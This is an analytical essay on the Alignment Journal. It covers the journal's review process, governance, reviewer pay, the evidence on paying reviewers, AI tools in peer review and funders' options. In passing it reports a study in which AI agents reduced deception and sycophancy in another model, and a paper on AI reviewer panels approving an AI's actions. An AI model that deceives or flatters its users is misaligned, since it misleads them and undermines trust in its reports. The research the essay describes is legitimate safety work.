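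Senior editors usually recruit an action editor to run each paper's review. Once a paper passes the initial check, the journal lists it publicly and lets any researcher volunteer to review it. Editors choose among the volunteers, look for other reviewers themselves, and normally take no more than one reviewer suggested by the authors. Volunteers are likely to be interested in the paper, though some will be interested because they are the author's friends or rivals. Another drawback for authors is that readers can work out that the journal rejected a listed paper if it never appears. Riedel and MacKinlay answer that several successful conferences already make rejections public.

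In the plans the Alignment Journal published for comment, review is semi-confidential. The discussion stays private, and reviewers are anonymous while it lasts, so that a junior researcher can criticise a senior one. If the journal accepts the paper, it names the reviewers by default. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, and the journal acknowledges that one of them could unjustly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out.

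One reviewer then writes the review summary. Under ODYSSEY's instructions, the suggested length was 150 to 500 words, and the writer was to describe specific weaknesses without giving an overall verdict. eLife's assessments instead give a verdict in a few standard terms that many readers misunderstand. Ordinary prose avoids that problem, but a committee with two hundred applicants can't scan it as quickly. The alignment journal plans a few awards, such as paper of the year, to give outsiders a simpler signal.

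Authors do not have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they cannot get a passage changed. Editors may be tempted to soften a criticism to avoid losing an accepted paper. ODYSSEY's organisers expected quarrels over this but saw very few. However, ODYSSEY's authors had less at stake because they could publish the same paper elsewhere.

Researchers cannot publish a paper in the Alignment Journal and then publish it again elsewhere, because the journal publishes the version of record. Riedel and MacKinlay expected an archival journal to earn more respect, and accepted that some researchers would be reluctant to commit a paper to an unknown journal. A young author can reduce the risk by first publishing a shorter version at a conference, because the journal considers papers that substantially extend earlier conference work.

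The clearest difference from eLife's current process is that the journal still accepts or rejects papers. It publishes summaries only of accepted papers, so the reports on rejected ones stay private, which is the waste Michael Eisen complained about.

### Who decides and who pays

Eight senior editors control the journal's scholarly decisions, including which papers it accepts and who joins or leaves their board. For now they decide policy by consensus. Riedel and MacKinlay, the managing editors, run operations and strategy and defer to the board on scholarship. Seven advisers can see how the journal handles papers but do not normally take part. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints about the editors.

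Like eLife in 2011, the journal is relying on its editors and advisers for its initial reputation. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe of University College London. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The critics of the 2021 proposal wanted to wait until the field had more professors at top universities, and it now has enough to fill much of an editorial board. Their colleagues on hiring committees may still not respect the journal.

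Some of them also have ties to the companies whose systems the field studies. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, and three of the advisers were at DeepMind or OpenAI when the journal introduced them. It would be hard to assemble a strong board without such people. But the journal will have to judge papers written by their colleagues, and its published plans left its policy on conflicts of interest undecided.

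The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support, and NTT Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecoms company, helped in kind. The journal is not yet a legal entity, though it is expected to become independent later. Its fiscal sponsor, a non-profit called Principles of Intelligence, receives and manages money on its behalf. ILIAD belongs to the same organisation. By comparison, eLife's founders committed five years of funding before they knew whether authors would submit papers.

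### What a reviewer could earn

The journal's published plans put the likely payment at $500 to $2,000 per review and offered a tentative formula:

payment = ($100 + $20 × pages) × quality + $100 × weeks early + $300 if the reviewer writes the summary

Appendices don't count as pages. "Quality" is 2 for a review that the editor considers excellent and 1 otherwise, and a review is early if it arrives before a nominal four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper:

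| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base ($100 + 20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | none | $500 |
| Early bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Review summary | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The journal would pay $2,100 for a paper with one reviewer of each kind, or $2,700 if it added a second standard reviewer. The higher figure is about three times what ODYSSEY spent and a little below the $3,000 average that Riedel and MacKinlay thought reasonable. They compared that average with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. The journal would also have to pay for reviews of papers it rejected, as eLife did. If it accepted half the papers it reviewed, an average of $3,000 per reviewed paper would mean $6,000 per published paper, before staff and software costs.

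The formula pays more for quality than for speed. On a 20-page paper, a reviewer who takes an extra week to turn a standard report into an excellent one loses $100 and gains $500. The formula also makes long papers more expensive to review, which Riedel and MacKinlay regard as fair because they take longer to check. It may pay too little for short papers, since a standard report on a ten-page paper, delivered on the deadline, would earn only $300.

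The doubling is the riskiest part, because it depends on an editor's opinion. Editors could favour their friends, and reviewers could suspect that they would earn more for praise than for criticism. Outsiders might also see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people, including many government scientists and foreign students on visas, can't accept payment. The journal intends to let them send the fee to a charity of their choice, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

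In October 2026 the Alignment Journal promised on its website to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but gave no amounts. The formula therefore indicates what the journal had in mind, which may differ from what it now pays.

### Does paying reviewers work?

A few journals in other fields have tested paying reviewers. In 2023 and 2024, *Critical Care Medicine* alternated between periods when it offered reviewers $250 and periods when it offered nothing. About 53 per cent of those offered money agreed to review, compared with 48 per cent of the others, and 50 per cent of paid invitations led to a finished report, compared with 42 per cent of unpaid ones. Paid reports arrived about a day sooner and were no better or worse. The journal paid everyone who delivered a report, including the many who would have done it for free, so 100 paid invitations cost about $12,500 and produced eight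 extra reports, or roughly $1,600 per extra report.

Review sped up far more at *Biology Open*. The journal recruited a pool of reviewers in advance, paid them £220 a paper and promised authors a first decision within seven working days. Decisions took 4.6 working days on average, compared with 38 in its usual process, and the editors were satisfied with the quality. But the pilot was small, and the reviewers had agreed beforehand to be available at short notice, which may have mattered more than the fee.

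The economists Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor separated the effect of deadlines from that of payment in an earlier trial with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly assigned referees to a six-week deadline, a four-week deadline, or a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it. A fourth group learned that the journal would publish how long each referee took. The shorter deadline made referees considerably faster even without payment, and the $100 made them faster still. Payment had little or no effect on the quality of reports or on how many people agreed to review.

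So there is reasonable support for the Alignment Journal's early bonus, though its four-week deadline might achieve much of the same effect at no cost. The evidence that paying reviewers attracts more of them is mixed. None of the three trials tested whether reviewers write better reports when an excellent one earns twice as much. The Journal of Finance pays $250 only if the editor certifies that a report was punctual and of high quality, but it adopted this policy without a trial. The Alignment Journal also pays larger sums, and $1,500 might persuade a busy expert to review when $250 would not.

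Riedel and MacKinlay call their payments an experiment and say they will change or scrap them if they see bad effects. They will find it hard to measure any benefits. *Critical Care Medicine* needed more than 700 invitations to detect a difference of a few percentage points, and a new journal with two or three reviewers per paper may take years to send that many.

### Language models in the review

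The journal intends to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, as long as they take responsibility for the result. Its managers think a ban would be impossible to enforce. The machine-learning conference ICML was more cautious in 2026. It asked authors and reviewers whether they preferred a process without language models or one that allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing text. In its surveys, about 40 per cent of reviewers strongly preferred the process without language models, and about 30 per cent strongly preferred the one that allowed them for those uses.

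The largest trial of machine reviews took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. Every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI report, which gave no score or recommendation and cost less than $1. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reports above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with a particularly large gap for finding technical errors. But 49.4 per cent of reviewers said the AI had missed things a human would catch, and only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. Its typical faults were nitpicking and poor judgement of whether a result was new or important.

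An AI system can help a theory journal's reviewers check a proof, but two of this journal's three criteria, insight and value, require the kind of judgement in which the AAAI reports were weakest. The journal is therefore developing a tool that looks for errors an editor can quickly confirm before a paper goes to reviewers. Later, the tool might automatically return a flagged paper to its authors and let them resubmit once they have considered the criticism. The journal may also buy a report on each paper from a specialised service, for about $30 to $50, and show it to reviewers only after they have sent in their own, so that they don't all start from the same list of faults.

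The journal also uses language models to suggest reviewers. Finding reviewers is a large part of an editor's work, and an alignment paper may need someone from economics or statistical physics whom the editor has never met. A bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it.

An AI system could also criticise the reviews. At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, a program checked more than 20,000 reviews in 2025 and privately sent suggestions to the reviewers, for example when a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reports. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. The Alignment Journal is considering something similar, with an editor checking the suggestions first.

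### The first submissions

The journal first invited selected authors to submit papers. On 22 October 2026 it opened submissions to everyone, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026). On that day its website listed four papers as under review and none as published.

Three of the four papers are theoretical. One gives a condition under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions. The condition concerns how the reviewers' goals combine, and it can hold even if none of them shares the user's goals. Another is about how accurately an AI's goals must match human values before it is safe to let it optimise hard. The third extends a proof that any sufficiently general and competent agent must contain a model of its environment, and that an observer could approximately reconstruct that environment by querying the agent.

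The fourth, "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", reviews more than twenty proposals for controlling a superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations. The journal says it will desk-reject surveys that lack deep synthesis, so an editor must have thought this one might have enough.

The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had none. This is weak evidence about a journal on its opening day, but the journal was founded to recruit reviewers, and anyone can see from the listing how quickly the other six places fill. Riedel and MacKinlay have also promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's response is positive.

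## Should alignment funders build venues and review systems?

The Alignment Journal has funding for one year. Its backers and other funders of alignment research will soon have to choose between renewing that funding, paying for reviews in some other way, and spending the money on more research. In the journal's first announcement, Riedel and MacKinlay admitted that the project could fail. They wrote that a badly run journal might become a bottleneck for people chasing status, or just waste researchers' time.

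### Papers that no existing venue suits

"AI safety via debate" proposes training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. When Forum readers discussed starting a journal in 2021, even a commenter who thought it was too early for one agreed that papers like this and "Logical Induction" were very hard to publish at conferences. Researchers felt some pressure to write more conventional papers instead. The commenter disliked this pressure but thought it was worth accepting to be part of a prestigious field.

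The Alignment Journal's organisers see different faults in other venues. Traditional journals take work from mathematics, philosophy or neuroscience but are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature and the problems behind it. Workshops sometimes accept unusual papers, but they filter poorly, are expensive to attend and don't give the author a formal publication.

All of this is testimony, much of it from people who want a journal, and a funder can't tell from it how many good papers went without a proper review. A funder could find out fairly cheaply by asking its grantees which papers from the past two years they failed to place, and paying a few outside experts to read them.

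Papers that do find a venue may still get too little scrutiny, because reviewing is a public good. A reviewer might spend ten hours on a paper and discover that its main theorem doesn't apply to the systems people care about. If forty researchers would otherwise each have spent an eight-hour day on the paper, she has saved them about 320 hours and gained almost nothing herself. A funder that supports many of those researchers does gain, because it pays for their time, so it is a more natural buyer of reviews than any single author or reader. But this is an argument for funding reviews rather than a journal, since a public report on a preprint would save the same 320 hours.

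### Prestige and information

MacKinlay and colleagues discussed the journal's economics in terms of "prestige and information externalities" on the day it opened to everyone. An externality is an effect on people who had no part in a decision. When a well-known researcher publishes a strong paper in a new journal, she raises the journal's prestige for everyone who publishes there later, but she takes the risk alone, so each author would rather wait for someone else to go first. A funder can make going first more attractive by paying for fast, careful reviews, or by promising to count the paper in its own grant decisions.

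Journal names carry some information. *Background*, by the mathematics journal publisher MSP, describes a journal's renown as a statistical measure, mostly an average of its past articles. Readers use it to decide what deserves their time, and funders and managers use it to decide whom to support. MSP grants that the measure is imperfect but thinks it is better than the other shortcuts readers might take. A new journal has no past articles to average, so it relies on the reputations of its editors.

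The information externality concerns what reviewers learn and readers never hear. The Alignment Journal's organisers complain that ordinary journals compress an expensive review into a single bit, accept or reject. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If a journal accepts 15 per cent of submissions, as eLife did in 2015, the average decision carries less:

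−(0.15 × log₂ 0.15 + 0.85 × log₂ 0.85) ≈ 0.61 bits

A 300-word summary can show a reader which result is new and which assumption looks doubtful, but a hiring panel may still prefer a simple accept-or-reject decision. The organisers hope their planned awards will let the journal attract the best work while keeping a modest bar for acceptance. They recognise, however, that if most of the prestige came from awards, editors would confer it through a process that is less transparent than acceptance and harder to appeal.

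### Research that AI systems write

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do a common kind of alignment research. The agents, built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known faults in another model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used scores on public benchmarks to improve the method. The strongest methods significantly reduced the faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

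Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Agents that started from the humans' ideas did no better than agents that didn't. Eight hours is short for a person, who might normally work on such a problem for months. But agents that can repeat a cycle like this many times a day could produce far more results than people can read. Mirror, an online interpretability journal, already publishes only research that language models conducted and wrote.

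Human reviewers matter less when a benchmark can settle whether a method works. Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly for that reason. They cite an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement is the only check, because errors can pass unnoticed. The Alignment Journal is looking mostly for papers that only human judgement can check. A language model can write a plausible thirty-page argument about an agent's incentives in minutes, and a specialist may need days to find the step that fails. At ODYSSEY's rate of 2.5 reports a paper, an increase from 100 papers to 1,000 would raise the number of reports needed from 250 to 2,500, and money can't quickly produce enough extra experts to write them.

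AI systems may also take over some of the reviewing. In one very preliminary comparison of 33 to 45 papers, the strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as closely as human ratings agreed with each other. The uncertainty ranges were wide, and two reviewers can agree on a score while missing the same error. Still, the shortage of checking might not last, so a funder should probably avoid building an expensive institution around human reports that a model could match in a few years.

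### Divided attention and a small circle

Some critics would rather improve the Alignment Forum and LessWrong than add another venue. Researchers already have to follow arXiv, lab blogs and several personal sites. One critic wanted funders to pay for good reviews on the Forum and to hire someone part-time to post links there to everything relevant. A journal need not give readers another site to follow, because its papers are already public and anyone can link to a review summary from the Forum. But it would compete with the Forum for editors' and reviewers' time.

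A commenter on *Idea*, an earlier proposal for an open-access AI safety journal, thought the journal would be worth the effort only if it became respectable, because outsiders might otherwise come to see AI safety as the fringe field that publishes in it. The present journal has several university professors among its senior editors, which makes that outcome less likely, but it will take several years of papers to know whether it is respected.

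Another objection, from 2021, is that funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often pick subjects because universities neglect them, then move on to the next neglected subject once the first has academic respect. A journal therefore can't give academic prestige to work that its funders chose for lacking it. That may be true of the newest ideas, but universities have become more interested in alignment since 2021, and the older ideas still need someone to check them.

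The small size of the field is a more serious problem. The journal and the ILIAD conferences belong to the same parent organisation. David Reinstein, who founded another reviewing organisation, The Unjournal, co-signed the journal's opening announcement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both projects. None of this is improper, but a funder who backs several venues for the sake of independence may find the same people in all of them.

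Anonymity offers limited protection in such a field. The Alignment Journal's organisers accept that an author can ask a language model to guess a reviewer's identity from the text of the report. They hope to recruit more reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and payment may help, because outsiders who doubt the new journal would at least be paid for their time. The supply of experts may also grow. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the journal's advisers, is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and have 30 to 100 by September 2027. They could review papers in the journal's field, although they will presumably also write papers that need reviewers.

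### When a funder pays both the author and the judge

Kent Anderson worried that eLife's editors, paid by HHMI and Wellcome, would judge papers by those funders' grantees. The same arrangement could make funding decisions in alignment circular. A fund would pay a researcher's salary and also pay for the journal that reviews her paper. She would cite the acceptance in her next application, and the fund would treat it as independent evidence even though it had helped pay for the review.

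Funders disagree about which approaches to alignment are promising, and a fund can favour its own view by renewing only venues whose editors happen to share it. Authors would soon notice which topics did well. This can distort research even if no editor is biased. The Alignment Journal's organisers concede that their funders "will naturally influence" how the journal develops.

One safeguard is that funders have no formal say in which papers the senior editors accept or who joins their board. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to make tests of AI capabilities more prestigious to publish. One of the organisers replied that the money would not be worth the risk of bias. The organiser would consider gifts from the companies' current or former employees, and hoped eventually to have a broad range of funders, as arXiv does.

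The length of the grant may matter as much as the written rules. eLife's founders committed money for five years, so its editors could annoy them without immediately putting the journal at risk. Editors who depend on a yearly renewal take a bigger risk when they annoy their funder. But a five-year grant is much harder to stop if the journal proves useless, so a funder gives up some flexibility by making the editors independent.

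### Whether the reviews would add anything

Reviewers don't have to reason better than the authors they correct, though the sceptic who commented on *Review AI alignment posts* thought they would have to. Someone who could never have found a proof can still notice that it uses a result outside the conditions where it holds. It is harder to answer the sceptic's other worry, that reviewers would skip the details and repeat old disagreements about whether such work is worth doing.

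When discussing whether the journal should admit philosophy, Riedel said he would decide its scope by asking whether reviewers could meaningfully improve a kind of work and whether publication could become a credible signal to other researchers. He added that a journal that excluded the work that matters would be pointless. These aims can conflict because good reviewers may disagree most about the most important arguments.

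Among medical projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2005, those with better scores from expert reviewers went on to produce more publications and citations. This gives some reason for optimism, because the reviewers were picking up something real, even from a proposal. Alignment theory has no equally accepted measure of success, so a funder would have to begin with a simpler test, such as sending 20 papers to two separate panels and seeing how often they found the same faults. The second panel would cost $60,000 at $3,000 a paper, the rate that the journal's organisers think reasonable. If the panels barely agreed, an outsider could learn little from either acceptance or a summary.

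### What 100 reviewed papers would cost

The table below estimates the cost of reviewing 100 papers in a year. The lean version uses two full-time staff and ODYSSEY's reviewing cost of about $850 a paper. The full version uses the $3,000 average and four staff, which matches the team that MacKinlay and colleagues describe: two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations. The figures for software, administration and each employee ($150,000, including taxes and overheads) are assumptions.

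| Illustrative year, 100 reviewed papers | Lean | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | $85,000 | $300,000 |
| Staff | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Specialised AI report on each paper ($30 or $50) | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Software, hosting, typesetting, legal costs | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $418,000 | $980,000 |
| Per reviewed paper | $4,180 | $9,800 |
| Per published paper, if half are accepted | $8,360 | $19,600 |

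Staff cost more than reviewers in both versions, so the debate over paying a reviewer $300 or $1,500 concerns the smaller part of the budget. The table also leaves out editors, whom the journal does not plan to pay. Payments to editors made up a third of eLife's publishing costs. If alignment editors tired of volunteering, as Distill's did, paying the action editor $1,000 a paper would add $100,000.

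These sums are modest compared with current AI safety grants. In 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced a programme for people starting AI safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The full budget is half of the largest grant for developing an idea and 5 per cent of the largest grant for building an organisation.

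The $980,000 could instead fund roughly 5 to 20 more papers, at $50,000 to $200,000 for a typical American paper. Reviewing is the better use only if it saves at least that much elsewhere. If one reviewed paper in ten had an error that would have led another team to waste a $100,000 project, and the review prevented it, the savings would be about $1 million, just enough to cover the reviewing. Nobody knows whether one in ten is realistic for alignment theory, but a journal could record how often its reviewers find an error that undermines a main claim.

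Experts' time is scarcer than money. If each of the 250 reports takes ten hours and an editor spends eight hours on each paper, the total is 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one researcher's working time. That isn't much for checking research that cost $5 million to $20 million, but it would come from people whose own work funders particularly value. The organisers think researchers should spend anywhere from none to a quarter of their working hours on reviewing. At a quarter, six people could write nearly all 250 reports, which would be efficient but would give them an unhealthy influence over the field.

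### What carries over from biology

Funders' publishing policies had most of their measurable success in making papers free to read, which alignment authors mostly do already. An alignment fund also can't get the value CZI got from funding bioRxiv, because arXiv already serves the field. It would be paying for checking, selection and a career signal, which are more expensive, and biology's record with them is less encouraging. Wellcome's platform provided public checking but little career signal. eLife did create a signal, with famous editors and £18 million for its first five years, and maintained it by rejecting most papers.

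eLife's trouble with Clarivate applies only in part. It lost more than half of its submissions in the year after it lost its impact factor. The Alignment Journal has no impact factor to lose, and computer-science departments look mainly at conferences. It also rejects papers that reviewers find unsound, so Clarivate's objection to eLife should not apply. But its organisers hope to attract mathematicians, philosophers and neuroscientists, who may need a recognised journal on their CVs. They plan to register the journal and give each paper a permanent identifier, which libraries and universities expect. If it succeeds with those authors, it may come to depend on indexers after all.

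Alignment funders could have more power over their field than cOAlition S had over science. The coalition's members supported about 4 per cent of the world's articles, so publishers and hiring committees could largely ignore their preferences. A few philanthropic funds probably pay for a much larger share of alignment theory outside AI companies, and they also support some of the employers. MacKinlay and colleagues list a senior editor who left a permanent university post to lead research at Timaeus, a small alignment organisation, and an adviser who co-founded a non-profit. Where such employers depend on grants, funders can discuss hiring standards with them directly, which Wellcome could rarely do with a biology department. But this concentration of funding also makes it more worrying when the same funder supports both the authors and the people who judge their work.

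Funders have little power over where AI company researchers publish. These researchers don't need journal articles to keep their jobs, and conditions on philanthropic grants don't bind them. Chen and colleagues' paper appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, where readers can find it without a journal. Companies might volunteer papers to show that outsiders had checked them, but reviewers could still lack access to the model or the data. eLife's founders faced these problems on a much smaller scale because the authors they wanted mostly worked in universities and research institutes.

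Reputation also grows slowly. Even with three of the richest funders in biology behind it, eLife took 18 months to get from its first meeting to its first submissions and another three and a half years to reach 833 papers a year. Quantum, a physics journal that reviews papers already on arXiv, is about ten years old, and the Alignment Journal's organisers consider it probably the most successful new physics journal of the past two decades. Quantum runs on volunteers and fees of about $700, which it waives for any author who asks. Its example suggests that a journal can earn respect without much money, but that a funder should expect to wait.

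For someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research within three years, a journal reputation that takes five years to build would come too late. But a good review of a flawed safety argument is useful the week it appears, so short timelines weaken the case for building prestige much more than the case for paying reviewers.

### Paying for reviews without a journal

The Unjournal, which Reinstein founded, commissions public evaluations of research that has already appeared elsewhere, mainly quantitative work in economics, policy and other social sciences. Experts write reports and give numerical ratings, a manager summarises them, and the authors can reply. The Unjournal does not publish the paper itself, so authors can send it to a journal at any time, and the organisation can compare its ratings with the standing of the journal that eventually takes the paper. It awards cash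 prizes to the work it judges strongest.

An evaluator can choose what to read, which suits a field that publishes on blogs. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (April 2026) asked whether to continue evaluating a post by the philosopher Toby Ord. He had argued from redacted charts that reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, was near its effective limit as a way to improve models. Nobody would have submitted that post to a journal. The team also discussed whether to cover more technical AI safety and how to avoid duplicating the Alignment Journal.

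Authors gain little from this approach. *Blueprint for an information revolution* (2021) argues that platforms for open evaluation have attracted few researchers because universities reward publication in prestigious journals, and the platforms have not become part of that reward system. *The Unjournal*, an overview for readers in the effective altruism movement, reports that the organisation had completed more than 55 sets of evaluations. It received $565,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. If that had been its whole budget, each set would have cost about $10,000, close to the figure for the full version of the journal above. This estimate is rough, because the organisation does other work and may have had other income, but it suggests that dropping the journal would not remove the cost of finding experts and managing their reports.

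### Five options compared

The costs in the table are for 100 papers a year. The preprint review costs assume one or two staff and the same payments to reviewers as above.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Independence from the funder | How easily the funder can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New journal | About $0.4–1 million | Reviews within months; reputation after years | Good if editors control decisions and have a long grant | Hard; authors have tied papers to its name |
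| Paid reviews of preprints | About $0.2–0.6 million | Months | Depends on who chooses papers and reviewers | Easy; reports stay useful |
| Support for existing venues | $85,000–300,000 for reviewers | The venue's next cycle | Strong; the venue has its own editors and other income | Easy |
| Grant conditions | Little, apart from monitoring | New grants first; papers follow later | Weak; the funder writes the rules | Easy to repeal |
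| Changed grant and hiring criteria | Mostly staff time | Next grant round; years at universities | Weak for grants, strong for hiring | Easy for grants, slow for hiring |

If a new journal closed, much of the harm would fall on its authors. The organisers have promised that accepted papers will stay online whatever happens, but a defunct journal's name doesn't help much in a job application, and its authors can't publish the same work again. Funders who pay for preprint reviews can stop next year without harming anyone who took part.

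Existing venues have the reputation that a new one lacks. A fund could pay specialists to review theoretical alignment papers for a conference, or pay for an alignment editor at an established journal. Either would save years of building a reputation, if the venue agreed. But many of the papers that led people to propose a journal were rejected because conference reviewers thought they were the wrong kind of work. Money would not fix this unless the venue also gave weight to the specialists' opinions, and its editors might see that as letting a funder buy influence.

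Grant conditions work best when compliance is easy to check. The NIH got far more papers deposited once it made deposit compulsory, and an alignment fund could require grantees to post their code or answer public criticism. It could also require everyone who posts a paper to review two or three others, which would roughly meet the field's need for reviews at no extra cost. Conferences already do something like this, and the Alignment Journal's organisers complain that the resulting reviews are rushed. A funder can check whether a grantee submitted a review much more easily than whether she thought hard about it.

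A fund's cheapest option is to change its own funding criteria, which would also make the other options more effective. An alignment fund could promise to consider public reviews and review summaries, as HHMI did with eLife's, whether they came from a journal, The Unjournal or a careful reader on the Forum. Authors would then have a reason to seek criticism even from a venue that no university recognised. The fund would need staff who understood the reviews. Otherwise they would judge papers by the venue's name, like the committees that Plan S failed to change.

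A fund that prefers a journal could still make the grant less risky. The Alignment Journal plans to keep its reviews of rejected papers private. If it rejects half the papers, then under the full budget about $150,000 a year would pay for reviews that only the authors and editors read. The journal could let those authors publish the reviews next to their preprints. Some would refuse, and reviewers would need to know in advance that their reviews might become public. But readers would get some use from the reviews in the first year, even if the journal never became prestigious.
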